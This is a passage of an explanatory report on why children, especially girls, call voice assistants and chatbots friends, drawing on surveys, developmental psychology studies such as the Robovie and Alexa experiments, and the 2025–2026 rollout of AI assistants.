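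Common Sense Media surveyed more than 1,000 teenagers nationwide about AI companions in April and May 2025. It defined companions as platforms that serve as "digital friends", such as Character.AI and Replika, according to Associated Press' *Teens say they are turning to AI for friendship*. More than 70% of the teenagers had used one, and half used them regularly. Of those surveyed, 31% found talking to a companion at least as satisfying as talking to real friends, and 33% had discussed something serious with AI instead of with a person.

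The 70% figure is higher than the 64% of teenagers who had used *any* chatbot in Pew's December report, although companions are only one kind of chatbot. Many of the teenagers probably counted ChatGPT as a companion, and the researchers said young people used it like one. The survey therefore can't show that 70% of teenagers had sought out an artificial friend. It also found that 80% prioritised real friendships and that half distrusted AI's advice, according to a summary published by CHC, a children's mental health organisation. Younger teenagers trusted companions more than older ones did.

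In its March 2026 survey, Common Sense Media asked children whom they would talk to first about their feelings or personal problems. Fifty-six percent chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% an AI chatbot. A yes-or-no question about friendship can't measure this preference, because a child can call both Alexa and the girl next door a friend. One child in the survey wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend." Among those who used AI, 11% agreed that it sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do.

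Far more had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI at some point. The share was 29% among AI users aged 9 to 12 and 39% among those aged 13 to 15. Both figures are below the 51% of girls aged 11 to 13 who told the Girl Scouts they had asked AI for help when sad, anxious or lonely, but asking for help covers more than discussing feelings.

### Voice assistants before the new models

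None of these surveys asked whether a voice assistant was a friend. The closest was the Digital Wellness Lab's survey from the winter of 2023–24, which asked parents what their children felt and believed. Bickham and colleagues reported that 62% of the parents agreed that the voice assistant made their child feel comfortable, 48% thought their child believed it had thoughts and emotions, and 38% thought their child believed it was a real person.

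These answers describe assistants that predate Alexa+ and its rivals. They suggest that a device that mainly played music and answered simple questions could already seem like somebody to many children. Recent advances in AI may therefore explain little of why 65% see one as a friend.

Parents of older children also gave lower scores when asked whether their child believed the assistant was a real person. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average was 3.30 for ages 3 to 5, 2.91 for ages 6 to 9 and 2.60 for ages 10 to 12. The scores for thoughts and emotions, and for comfort, fell with age too. If seeing a device as a friend follows the same pattern, it would become less common as girls grow up, even while they use AI more, but the Girl Scouts' release suggests that it becomes more common.

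### Do children enjoy AI?

Young people seem to like AI surprisingly little, according to Common Sense Media's October census. Only 15% of tweens and 11% of teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot". AI had the widest gap between use and enjoyment of all the screen media in the census. The Youth AI Safety Institute reported that 4% of young people chose ChatGPT as the platform they couldn't live without, while 66% of tweens chose YouTube.

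Among girls who use chatbots, 62% see them as friends, but only 15% of tween users enjoy AI a lot. If both figures applied to the same children, no more than about a quarter of those who see chatbots as friends would enjoy AI a lot. This calculation is crude, since the first figure covers girls aged 5 to 13 and the second covers tweens of both sexes. But most children enjoy being with their friends, and the gap is so wide that "friend" must often mean something fairly mild.

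The Institute suggests that enjoyment may be low because young people treat AI as a tool and don't expect to love it, or because they have mixed feelings about using it. Pew Research Center's results for teenagers favour the first explanation. Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers and their parents from 25 September to 9 October 2025. McClain, Anderson and colleagues reported that 57% of the teenagers had used chatbots to find information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun.

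The tool explanation fits younger children less well. In the March survey, 91% of AI users aged 9 to 12 had used AI for entertainment or just for fun, compared with 74% for schoolwork. They apparently play with AI without liking it very much.

Common Sense Media asked AI users of all ages how hard it would be to stop using AI for a month, and 80% said "not too hard" or "not at all hard". But among daily users, 42% said it would be hard. Enjoyment is also an imperfect test of friendship. A girl who writes to a chatbot at night because the other girls have stopped talking to her may value it a great deal without enjoying it. The averages suggest that AI friendship is shallow for most children, but they don't rule out a minority for whom it is serious.

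### Do girls differ from boys?

A survey of only girls can't show that they differ from boys. The Girl Scouts' release doesn't say outright that girls befriend AI more than boys do, but a reader could easily infer this from a report about AI's growing emotional role "in girls' lives". The surveys that asked both sexes don't support that idea.

| Question | Boys | Girls | Source and base |
|---|---|---|---|
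| Use chatbots daily | 42% | 30% | Bickham and colleagues (2026), US chatbot users aged 13–17 |
| Agree that chatbots can serve as a friend | 46% | 33% | Same |
| Often use chatbots for companionship | 39% | 24% | Same |
| Often use chatbots to express thoughts and feelings | 35% | 26% | Same |
| Have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% | 37% | Common Sense Media, AI users aged 9–17 |
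| Have practised conversations or social skills with AI | 39% | 41% | Same |
| Have used AI for entertainment or fun | 93% | 84% | Same |
| Would talk to an AI chatbot first about feelings | 6% | 4% | Common Sense Media, all aged 9–17 |

In the Digital Wellness Lab's survey, American boys reported more social use of chatbots than girls on every measure, by margins too large to attribute to chance. In Common Sense Media's survey, boys and girls were equally likely to have discussed their feelings with AI. The two results are compatible because the Lab counted teenagers who *often* used chatbots this way, while Common Sense Media counted anyone who had ever done so. Boys and girls may be equally likely to try it, with more boys making it a habit.

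The boys' lead may also appear only in adolescence. Among AI users aged 9 to 12, 91% of boys and 90% of girls had used it for fun, compared with 94% of boys and 80% of girls among teenage users. A survey of boys aged 5 to 13 might therefore have produced much the same numbers as the Girl Scouts' survey of girls.

Family income made a much bigger difference than sex. In the same Common Sense Media survey, 49% of AI users in households earning under $50,000 had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, compared with 28% in households earning $100,000 or more. The Girl Scouts might learn more about which girls are most likely to confide in AI by comparing income groups than by comparing girls with boys.

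### The closest comparable questions

The table compares the Girl Scouts' results with those from the closest question in another survey. Girls rated AI for homework help much more favourably relative to their parents than children in the other survey did when they chose whom to ask first. But the figure for being taught how to check what AI says was the same in both surveys.

| Girl Scouts question | Girls aged 5–13 | Closest question elsewhere | Result |
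|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least once a day | 51% (ages 8–10: 56%; 11–13: 60%) | Use any type of AI daily; voice assistants not listed (Common Sense Media, March 2026) | Ages 9–12: 17% |
| See voice assistants as friends | 65% of users | Parents say the assistant makes their child feel comfortable (Bickham and colleagues, 2024) | Users aged 3–12: 62% |
| See chatbots or companions as friends | 62%, probably of users | Agree that chatbots "can serve as a friend" (Bickham and colleagues, 2026) | Users aged 13–17: 38% (girls: 33%) |
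| Have asked AI for help when feeling low | 47% of AI users (ages 11–13: 51%) | Have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI (Common Sense Media, March 2026) | AI users aged 9–12: 29%; 13–15: 39% |
| Think AI is better than their parents at helping with homework | 47% | Would ask an AI chatbot first for help with schoolwork (Common Sense Media, March 2026) | Ages 9–12: 14% |
| Have had teaching in how to judge whether AI information is true | 42% | School or teacher has covered this during the school year (Common Sense Media, March 2026) | Ages 9–12: 42% |

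## What does a child mean by calling a device a friend?

The girls in the Girl Scouts survey were aged 5 to 13, and children's idea of a friend changes a lot over those years. Between 6 and 8, children define friendship mainly by what friends do together, according to a child development textbook from Macmillan. A best friend is someone they play with all the time and share everything with. They also weigh a friendship's benefits against its drawbacks, so it helps if a friend is close by and has interesting toys. Later, children come to expect mutual trust and commitment, according to a course text from Lumen Learning.

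A smart speaker fits younger children's idea of a friend fairly well. It is always in the kitchen, plays songs and tells jokes on request, and is an interesting toy. It is a poorer fit for a 13-year-old who expects a friend to keep her secrets and stick up for her at school.

### From playing together to sharing secrets

Buhrmester and Furman (1987), in *The Development of Companionship and Intimacy*, measured this change in 417 American children in three school grades, whose average ages were 7.5, 10.4 and 13.4. The children rated how much companionship they had with each important person in their lives, from 1 (little or none) to 5 (extremely much). Companionship meant playing, going places and spending free time together. They also rated how much they told each person their secrets and private feelings. The table gives the girls' average ratings.

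| Average age | Companionship with best female friend | Confiding in best female friend | Confiding in mother | Confiding in father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 3.28 | 2.83 | 3.48 | 3.55 |
| 10.4 | 3.58 | 3.26 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 13.4 | 3.96 | 3.79 | 3.07 | 2.57 |

The youngest girls played with their best friend but confided more in their parents. By 10 they confided roughly equally in both, and by 13 they confided much more in the friend. Boys' ratings for confiding in a best male friend changed much less (2.95, 2.76 and 3.19). Girls may therefore be younger than boys when "friend" comes to mean someone to confide in.

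The children in all three grades attached about the same importance to having someone to confide in, but whom they chose changed with age. Among the youngest girls, how much they told their best friend was almost unrelated to how much they confided in people generally (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). Among the 10-year-olds, the correlation was 0.61. The children were mostly white and from comfortable suburban families in the 1980s, so the exact ages may differ for other girls.

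Children still value playing together after they begin to value sharing secrets. In *Children's Conceptions of Friendship*, Furman and Bierman (1984) tested children in second, fourth and sixth grade. A friend's character became more important to them with age, while the importance of what a friend does stayed the same. *Sex differences in friendships and loneliness in autistic and non-autistic children* describes an earlier study in which Bauminger and Kasari asked children aged 7 to 14 what a friend is. Of the non-autistic children, 90% mentioned companionship, 74% affection and 68% sharing thoughts and feelings.

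Some psychologists think the basic idea of friendship hardly changes with age. *The Nature of Friendship* (Guilford Press, 2011) describes a distinction by Hartup and Stevens between friendship's "deep structure", which is give and take at every age, and its surface, which is play for small children and takes other forms later. A voice assistant offers limited give and take. It answers when a girl speaks to it and thanks her for being polite, but it doesn't need any favours from her.

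When a 6-year-old says that Alexa is her friend, she may mean that it is fun. A 12-year-old may mean that she tells it things, although she could also just mean that it is fun. Girl Scouts of the USA has not published the friendship answers by age, so either meaning could be the more common one among the 65%.

### Pretending, believing and one-sided bonds

Children can treat a device as a person without believing that it is one. Psychologists use the term anthropomorphism for treating or seeing something non-human as if it were human. In *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, Festerling and Siraj (2021) include how people behave towards the thing, how they feel about it and what they think it is. These don't always go together. A girl may say please to Alexa because her mother insists, or feel guilty after shouting at it, without thinking that it has feelings.

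She may also be pretending. A child who pours tea for a toy bear would be astonished if the bear drank it. Festerling and Siraj point to research showing that even young children who treat toys as people clearly distinguish imagination from reality.

A third possibility is that the child is describing a parasocial relationship, a bond with a figure that can't return it. Children form such bonds with television characters and can miss them when a series ends. A voice assistant is a less obvious case because it replies, so a girl has more reason to feel that the bond is mutual.

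A survey with one question about friendship can't separate these possibilities. Psychologists who interview children at length have had more success.

### The robot in the closet

The most detailed experiment used Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels from a Japanese laboratory. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes how 90 American children got on with it. There were 30 children each at ages 9, 12 and 15, with equal numbers of girls and boys in each group. The researchers secretly operated the robot, which let it do things it could not have done by itself and gave every child nearly the same experience.

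Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie. The robot greeted the child by name, shook hands and gave a short tour of an aquarium. It said it was interested in coral and asked the child to move a ball out of its way. While briefly alone with the child, it complimented the child's "orange" shoes, which were actually a different colour, then apologised and said it didn't see colours well. The two played a guessing game, and the robot asked for a hug.

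During the next round, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie protested that this was unfair. The experimenter replied that it was just a robot, and Robovie said the remark hurt its feelings. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, Robovie said it was scared of the dark closet and begged to stay out.

Nearly all the children had behaved sociably. For example, 94% hugged the robot. More than half did not correct its mistake about the shoes, and 37% of those children later said they had wanted to be polite or found the moment awkward. One said, "I just sort of met him, don't want to like embarrass him."

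An interview of about 50 minutes followed. The table gives the share of children who clearly gave each answer listed. Kahn and colleagues did not include undecided or in-between answers in that share.

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
| I might spend time with it if I were lonely | 80% | 97% | 77% | 84% |
| I might go to it for comfort if I were sad | 53% | 60% | 52% | 55% |
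| I could trust it with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% | 57% |
| It has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Putting it in the closet was wrong | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| A person can't own it | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| A person can't sell it | 17% | 12% | 3% | 11% |

Very few of the children objected to somebody selling the device, so they had an unusual kind of friend in mind. Only 14% said it was alive, while 48% said it was not. The other 38% wouldn't choose and talked about something in between. "He's like, he's half living, half not," one child said.

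The children were also divided on how to treat the robot. Just over half thought it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98% for a person and none for a broom. Only 11% objected to a person selling Robovie, but 63% objected to aliens selling robots like it in an imaginary story where the aliens find Earth with robots and no people. Many children apparently thought the robot deserved some protection, but that an owner's rights came first.

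Boys and girls did not differ on any measure. Answers did differ by age, mainly between 12 and 15. The gap between the 9- and 12-year-olds on friendship was a single child. The fall at 15 came largely from a group of children with fairly low scores for mind, friendship and moral standing. When the researchers sorted the children by their overall pattern of answers, this group included 14 of the 30 oldest children, compared with 11 of the 60 younger ones. Most of the other 15-year-olds answered much as the younger children did.

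If the same pattern holds for voice assistants, friendship would not decline much within the survey's age range, because the oldest girls were 13.

The Robovie study's setup made positive answers more likely, though. The robot had a body and greeted the child by name, and just before the interview the child had heard it tell the experimenter that its feelings were hurt. A child who then said that it had feelings may simply have believed what it said. The questions were also easy to say yes to, since they asked whether Robovie *can* be a friend and whether the child *might* seek comfort. A voice from a plain speaker would probably have scored lower.

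Kahn and colleagues considered whether the children were only playing along, as an audience does with an actor. They thought this unlikely, because the children kept to their views through a long interview in which the researchers sometimes pressed them to explain. They also cited an experiment by Severson with a stuffed dog and a robot dinosaur called Pleo. When children aged 7 and 10 said that one of these could feel, she asked whether they had to pretend that it could. The children said they were pretending with the dog but not with Pleo.

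### Alexa and the vacuum cleaner

Few families own a humanoid robot, so Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about two machines that many of them knew. These were Alexa and the Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner that moves around a room by itself. For comparison, they added Nao, a small humanoid robot that few of the children had seen.

The children watched a video of each machine at work, about 20 seconds long, and then answered questions about whether it could think, get scared or feel a tickle, and whether it was okay to hit it. A child who said yes then chose between "a little bit", "a medium amount" and "a lot". Answers were scored from 0 for "no" to 3 for "a lot".

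Alexa averaged 1.06 for mental abilities such as thinking and knowing good from bad, close to the humanoid robot's 1.19 and well above the Roomba's 0.66. Alexa has no face or limbs, so the children seem to have rated it highly mainly because it can talk. They were much less likely to think that it could feel hunger or pain. In Duke University's *'Roomba is like your pet and Alexa is like your friend'*, Kushnir used the comparison in the title to sum up the difference between the two devices. The comparison is her interpretation, because the children rated the machines' ability to think and feel, not whether they were friends.

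The average score of 1.06 is also modest, equivalent to saying that Alexa has a mind "a little bit". Scores fell by about 0.16 points for each year of age. Since the children's average age was 7.5, this works out at about 1.5 for a 5-year-old and 0.5 for an 11-year-old, so most of the belief had gone by the end of primary school.

The children also rated whether each machine was more like a computer or a person, on a scale from 0 (a computer, a lot) to 5 (a person, a lot). Alexa averaged 1.07, and the younger children put it on the computer side as readily as the older ones did. Although a 5-year-old may well believe that Alexa thinks, she doesn't take it for a person.

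Younger children did believe the machines had more freedom to choose. Flanagan and colleagues described Alexa saying something that made a person cry, and 79% of the children thought it could have chosen not to say it. Children began to recognise at around 8 that programming limits what a machine can do, but only at around 10 that it can keep a machine from avoiding harm. But children of all ages tended to say that hitting or yelling at the machines was not okay, for different reasons. One 10-year-old worried that "the microphone sensors might break", and another that the robot would be sad. A yes-or-no question would have counted these answers together, although the first child was protecting property and the second a friend.

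Most of the children came from one small university town and had parents with degrees, but other researchers have found much the same mixture. Girouard-Hallam, Streble and Danovitch (2021) asked children about a familiar voice assistant's mind, social abilities and moral standing. Hamzagic's *Alexa, are you real?* summarises this and similar studies as showing that by about 6, children know a smart speaker is not alive, yet may still think that it can be a friend and that people shouldn't be rude to it or destroy it. Flanagan and colleagues report that in the 2021 study, younger children were more willing than older ones to give the assistant moral standing.

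Hamzagic also describes interviews by Xu and Warschauer with children aged 3 to 6. More than 85% thought that a smart speaker had mental abilities and more than 65% that it had emotional ones, but most noticed that it was a small device and said that people had programmed it to do these things. Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, studied children's experience of the speakers in their own homes. Hamzagic reports that these children, aged 6 to 11, also knew that people had made and programmed the speakers, but overestimated the speakers' intelligence and were unsure whether the devices had feelings.

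### Chatbots and young children

Studies with current chatbots are newer and have small samples. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025), 23 children aged 5 and 6 made up stories with Fluffo, a cartoon red panda whose lines came from the language model GPT-4. Each child told a story with Fluffo, with a parent, and with both together. A researcher checked each line before Fluffo spoke it.

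Afterwards the children answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do, with five questions of each kind.

| Average number of "yes" answers out of 5 | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving, such as seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Emotions, such as being happy or sad | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagination, such as pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowledge, such as understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |

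The children gave their parents higher scores on all four, so they were not just saying yes to everything. But Fluffo's scores were still very high, well above the mild belief in Alexa's mind that Flanagan and colleagues found. This may be partly because the researchers introduced Fluffo as a character who lived in the nearby mountains. A child who says Fluffo can be sad could be right about the character, as she would be about Eeyore, without having any view about the software.

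The children also wore caps that shone near-infrared light into the head to measure blood oxygen, which rises where the brain is working harder. Kim and colleagues focused on the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that people use to work out what somebody else is thinking. Among the 18 children with usable recordings, those who thought Fluffo could see and hear more had more activity on the right side of this area when they were alone with it (correlation of 0.68). When a parent joined in, the relationship reversed (−0.66).

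Kim and colleagues suggest that children who believed the panda could perceive them were trying harder to read its mind, and that a parent's explanations made this less necessary. The result fits the idea that these children meant what they said, but it can't establish what they believed, since a child puzzled by an odd new toy may use the same part of the brain. The session with the parent also always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new. Children with more activity while alone with Fluffo also tended to report feeling more scared at the end, so children who more strongly sense a mind in a toy don't always find it friendly.

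When asked whom they would like to tell stories with next time, 10 of 20 children chose Fluffo and their parent together, six chose only Fluffo, three chose only their parent, and one didn't know. Children who thought Fluffo had more of a mind were no more likely to choose it, though the group was too small to be sure.

Slightly older children give more sceptical answers. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) told 37 children aged 6 to 10 about a "SmartBot" that could write and make pictures, and about a teacher called Ms. Shelby. The children then looked at short texts and pictures and decided which of the two had made each one. They were right 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while adults were right 59% of the time. The children tended to credit the teacher too often.

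This tested whether children can recognise AI's work, not whether they trust it. The most relevant result on trust is that only 22% thought the SmartBot always gave correct information. While 95% said that it was not alive and only 22% said that it had feelings, 49% said that it could think for itself and 51% that it could choose to do things.

Those last two figures may not show a serious misunderstanding, because the children answered similarly about Ms. Shelby, the teacher. On the four questions about choosing, deciding, thinking for oneself and always being correct, they said yes 46% of the time for her and 43% for the SmartBot. Even if no child thought she was always correct, the children must have denied in about four in ten answers to the other three questions that a human being could choose, decide or think for herself. Children are unlikely to believe that about their own teachers.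 They may have found the questions confusing or taken Ms. Shelby for a character in a game, so the 49% for the SmartBot is weak evidence of what they think about AI.

### A mistake or a new category?

Children may call a device a friend because they misjudge what it is. On this reading, they hear a voice that answers them and wrongly conclude that it has a mind. Festerling and Siraj report that the psychologist Sherry Turkle has argued that children who develop a sense of friendship with voice assistants may forget what it means to be human.

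Kahn and colleagues prefer another reading, which they call highly speculative. They think children may be forming a new category for things that are neither people nor objects. They compare this to asking somebody whether an orange object is red or yellow. The person may well say both or neither without being confused about colours.

The category reading explains several results that would otherwise seem contradictory. Children said that Robovie could be a friend and also that somebody could sell it, a combination that fits neither a person nor an ordinary object. Children of all ages called Alexa a computer, yet many still thought it had a mind. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of studies of chatbots based on large language models, similarly describes children who waver between treating AI as a peer who deserves respect and as an object they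 can manipulate.

But a child who has a separate category for Alexa can still be wrong about what belongs in it. Sixty percent of the children thought that Robovie had feelings. When the interviewer mentioned another child's theory that a person at a computer was controlling the robot, 81% said that the other child was wrong. The researchers were in fact operating it, and had gone to some trouble to deceive the children. Fifty-seven percent would have trusted Robovie with a secret, even though researchers were controlling it and the laboratory had four video cameras.

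From about age 6, children know that a speaker isn't alive, and very few confuse it with a person. But they often seem to be wrong about whether it has feelings, how much it understands, whether it could have chosen to act differently, and who else might be listening. These mistakes matter if a girl confides in the device, because a 9-year-old who knows that Alexa is a machine may still think it will keep her secret.

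The youngest children are the most likely to make this mistake. In the 2026 review, only older children showed signs of understanding a chatbot's limits from its disclaimers, while children in the developmental stage that usually lasts until about age 7 showed none.

In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) tested whether children need to believe a device has a mind to want it as a friend. They showed 95 children aged 6 to 9 pictures of four robots that looked identical apart from their colour. They told the children that one robot could think, remember and make choices, another could feel happiness and love, a third could feel hunger and pain, and the fourth could do none of the things that the child could do.

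On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot), the children's wish to be friends averaged 2.26 for the thinking robot, 2.38 for the loving one, 2.17 for the one with bodily feelings and 1.19 for the one with no abilities. Any kind of mind made a robot much more attractive as a friend, and the kind hardly mattered. Since the robots were otherwise the same, the descriptions must have caused the difference. But the descriptions covered more than minds. Only the thinking robot was explicitly described as able to talk to others, and a robot that can't do anything a child can do may not appeal as a friend, whether or not it has a mind.

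Even the robot that children had just heard had no mind scored above zero, so some were willing to befriend it. For them, a friend may only need to be nice to have around. This fits Common Sense Media's finding that few children enjoy AI a lot, which suggested that "friend" often means something mild.

### Believing less and asking more

The Girl Scouts' figures suggest that older girls may be slightly more likely to ask AI for help when they feel bad, though the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, it seems strange, because children become less inclined to believe that devices have minds as they get older.

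The Robovie results suggest that some teenagers would seek comfort from a robot they don't think has feelings. The share of children who thought Robovie had feelings fell from 70% at age 12 to 43% at 15, but the share who might go to it for comfort fell only from 60% to 52%, about the same as at age 9. So more of the 15-year-olds would have sought comfort from Robovie than thought it could feel. People take comfort from music and diaries without thinking these care about them, and a teenager could use a robot in the same way.

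Children also trust devices for different things as they get older. In *Is the Device Always Right?*, Girouard (2021) introduced children aged 4 and 5 and children aged 7 and 8 to an unfamiliar voice assistant. The younger children saw it as more human and trusted it to know personal facts about the researcher, while the older ones trusted it about science and culture. The older children had begun to treat it as a source of information, and a girl who asks ChatGPT how to stop worrying about a test may be doing the same.

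Both trends could be real, because they concern different things. A 6-year-old might think Alexa has feelings but never tell it about her own, while her 12-year-old sister might think it's a program but ask it what to do about a falling-out. The younger girl would be more likely to misunderstand the device, and the older one to rely on it. Counting the girls who call a device a friend would not show which of them misunderstand it or which rely on it.

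The sisters' positions may not last, because most of the evidence that belief fades comes from robots and older voice assistants. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children learn a machine's limits partly by running into them. A 6-year-old in their study said that Alexa couldn't get upset, explaining that she had tried it and Alexa had answered, "I'm not sure about that." A chatbot that always has a fitting reply gives children fewer chances to discover its limits. In their data, however, children who had used more kinds of technology did not believe less in the machines' minds, so growing up may matter more than experience with technology.

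Langer and colleagues found no clear decline with age in how human the SmartBot seemed to children between 6 and 10. They suggest that AI without a physical body may blur the line between human and machine for longer. Their sample of 37 children was too small to settle this. The correlation with age was −0.19, in the same direction as in the earlier research, but it would have had to reach about −0.32 to be statistically significant.

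## What in the devices makes children treat them as friends?

Children's ideas about a machine depend partly on what it does. Even a short exchange with a voice assistant, such as a 7-year-old asking Alexa for a joke, follows the pattern of a conversation between people.

### One joke, step by step

The speaker's microphones are always on, but at first only a small program inside the speaker uses them, checking the sounds in the room against the wake word. When it detects "Alexa", the speaker lights up and starts sending a recording to Amazon's computers. The girl begins by calling a name, as she would to get her brother's attention, and the light shows her that it worked. The speaker is also available at any hour, even when her brother is asleep or cross with her.

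Speech recognition software then turns the recording into text by estimating which words best fit the sounds. Other software works out what the speaker wants. An older assistant matches the request to a type its developers prepared for, in this case a joke, and picks one from a collection. People wrote such replies in advance, often in the first person. Even the reply to a question the software can't handle may use "I". The reply "I'm not sure about that" convinced one 6-year-old that Alexa couldn't get upset, but its wording suggests that there is somebody there to be unsure.

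Finally, speech synthesis software turns the text of the joke into speech with the rhythm and intonation of a human voice. The speaker then goes quiet, and the girl can laugh, groan or ask for another, so the two take turns as people do in conversation.

Griffin and Powell (2025), in *‘Alexa, what do you mean to me?’*, reviewed 30 studies, mostly with adult users, of people's relationships with smart speakers. They list a name, a human-like voice, a gendered persona and humorous remarks among the features that make a speaker seem like a person. They also draw on an older idea from computing research that people respond socially, out of habit, to any machine that gives enough social cues. Users say "thank you" or "good morning" to a speaker even though they know they don't need to.

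The machine must also seem to be the source of its own words. A telephone also carries a human voice, but that voice belongs to someone on the other end, such as a grandmother. Nobody is on the other end of Alexa, so children thank the speaker itself.

Companies add further cues for children. In 2023 Amazon announced a children's speaker that could greet its owner and tell jokes in the theme of Disney princesses or Marvel's Avengers. Amazon's children's mode also gives "positive reinforcement" when a child says "please". Parents probably welcome the manners, but the feature also encourages a child to talk to a speaker as she would to a person.

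Even so, Griffin and Powell point out that these speakers could not start a conversation or express wants and thoughts of their own, so they classify people's bonds with the speakers as parasocial.

### From stock replies to open conversation

Large language models changed this by writing a new reply each time. Magid (2025), in *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids*, tried a children's speaker running Alexa+. He could ask follow-up questions without repeating the wake word, so the exchange sounded less like a series of commands. When he asked for a story about a blue rabbit and a boy named Noah, the speaker made one up. It also adjusted its answers for children. A question about birth control got the suggestion to ask a parent or doctor, while a regular Echo speaker gave a detailed medical explanation. (Amazon provided the speaker, and ConnectSafely, the organisation that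 republished the review, receives money from Amazon Kids.)

With the older assistant, an exchange usually ended when the girl had her song or joke. A feature called Explore with Alexa can keep the conversation going. According to Amazon's *About the New Explore with Alexa*, children can talk about "virtually any topic", and the assistant guides the conversation and suggests new subjects. To stop, a child has to say "Goodbye", as she would to a person.

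Memory also makes a difference. An assistant that keeps a record of earlier conversations can ask on Friday how Thursday's spelling test went. Apple's new version of Siri keeps a history of conversations, according to Brome (2026) in *iOS 27 Intros Siri AI*. Children seem to care whether a device remembers them. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* describes children who tested whether a chatbot remembered details about them. Some became frustrated when their "friend" repeated itself or forgot what they had shared.

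The new assistants can also express sympathy more convincingly. An older assistant could answer "I'm sad" with the same reply for every child. A language model has learned from its training text how people comfort one another, so it can write a kind sentence about whatever has made a particular girl sad, whether or not it has feelings. The voice can also make the sympathy more convincing, and on some iPhones users can now adjust how expressive Siri sounds.

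### Which assistants had changed?

Amazon was ahead of its rivals on home speakers. TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026) reported that some customers had used Alexa+ since March 2025, almost a year before its general release. Hively's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (2026) reported that by October 2026, Prime members could use it on Echo speakers, tablets, the web and a phone app. But Magid noted that some older Echo speakers would keep the original Alexa, so a girl with a hand-me-down speaker may still have that version.

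Google's Gemini began to reach American home speakers in October 2025, but Thurrott (2026) reported its arrival on children's supervised accounts only on 31 March 2026, 12 days after the survey closed. A girl could still have talked to a speaker that her parents had upgraded. Schenck (2026) reports in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* that the upgrade was still optional in November and that the old assistant will stop working on home devices on 2 August 2027.

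The change came faster on Android phones. *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link* (9to5Google, 2025) reported in April 2025 that children under 13 with supervised accounts would soon get Gemini and could make it their phone's main assistant. *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Google planned to begin removing Google Assistant from phones on 4 September 2026. The removal was widespread by the end of that month, according to *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* (Li, 2026).

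Apple was last, launching the new Siri on 14 September 2026 and only for newer devices. Christoffel (2026) reported in *Here are the requirements to get Siri AI in iOS 27* that it needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later and does not run on Apple's HomePod speaker. Children who inherit their parents' old phones will often still have the earlier version.

In March 2026, a girl was most likely to meet the new kind of assistant through Alexa or an Android phone. By December, all three companies offered the new kind to children or their families, although many old devices were still in use. If Girl Scouts of the USA repeated its survey now and more girls called their voice assistant a friend, the reason might be that the assistants had changed, rather than the girls.

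### Three reasons to see a person in a machine

Cues alone don't explain why one child treats a smart speaker as a friend while another ignores it. Both reviews use a three-factor theory of anthropomorphism that the psychologist Nicholas Epley and two colleagues proposed in 2007.

The theory starts with human-like cues. People know more about people than about anything else, so when something speaks, they first think of what they know about people. They are more likely to apply that knowledge when they want to predict what a thing will do, because a puzzling machine is easier to deal with if it seems to have reasons. They are also more likely to apply it when they want company, and people who lack company want it more.

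The 2026 review covers 35 studies of children and chatbots and sorts the features that encouraged anthropomorphism under these headings. It also found a group of features that the theory had not predicted. The table shows how many studies each appeared in.

| Factor | Design feature | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like cues | Human-like persona | 19 | A name and life story, a gendered or accented voice, saying "I" |
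| Wish for company | Supportive companionship | 16 | Introducing itself as "your AI friend", encouragement, humour |
| Wish to predict | Help that adapts to the child | 14 | Questions that get harder, extra prompts for a silent child |
| Added by the review | Non-human character | 10 | An emu, a penguin, a friendly tree, a talking lagoon |

Many of the studies appear in more than one row. The numbers show how often researchers reported a feature, not how strongly it affected children, so a persona doesn't necessarily matter more than companionship.

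The review's example for the wish to predict is also a loose fit. It argues that adaptive help makes children more confident and less uncertain, but in the theory, people see a mind in a machine because they are uncertain and want an explanation. A better example comes from another part of the review, which found 12 studies where children explained a chatbot's failures in human terms. When one went silent, they suggested that it was hungry, tired, scared or dead. So a faulty assistant can seem human too, at least for a while, though some children eventually got so frustrated that they gave up on the chatbot.

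The emus and lagoons suggest that a machine doesn't have to look human for children to treat it as a person. The review concludes that conversation alone can be enough, and that giving a chatbot a robot's face may achieve less than designers hope. Children's views of Alexa, which has no face, also suggest this. But the animals and trees had personalities too, and children have learned from cartoons to expect animals to talk. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to compare how children respond to the same conversation from a character and from a plain box.

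Few of the 35 studies made such comparisons. Only three were purely quantitative, most lasted one session or a few short ones, and 28 used OpenAI's models. The studies are good evidence of how children behave around friendly chatbots, but weaker evidence of which feature causes that behavior.

### Toys that talk

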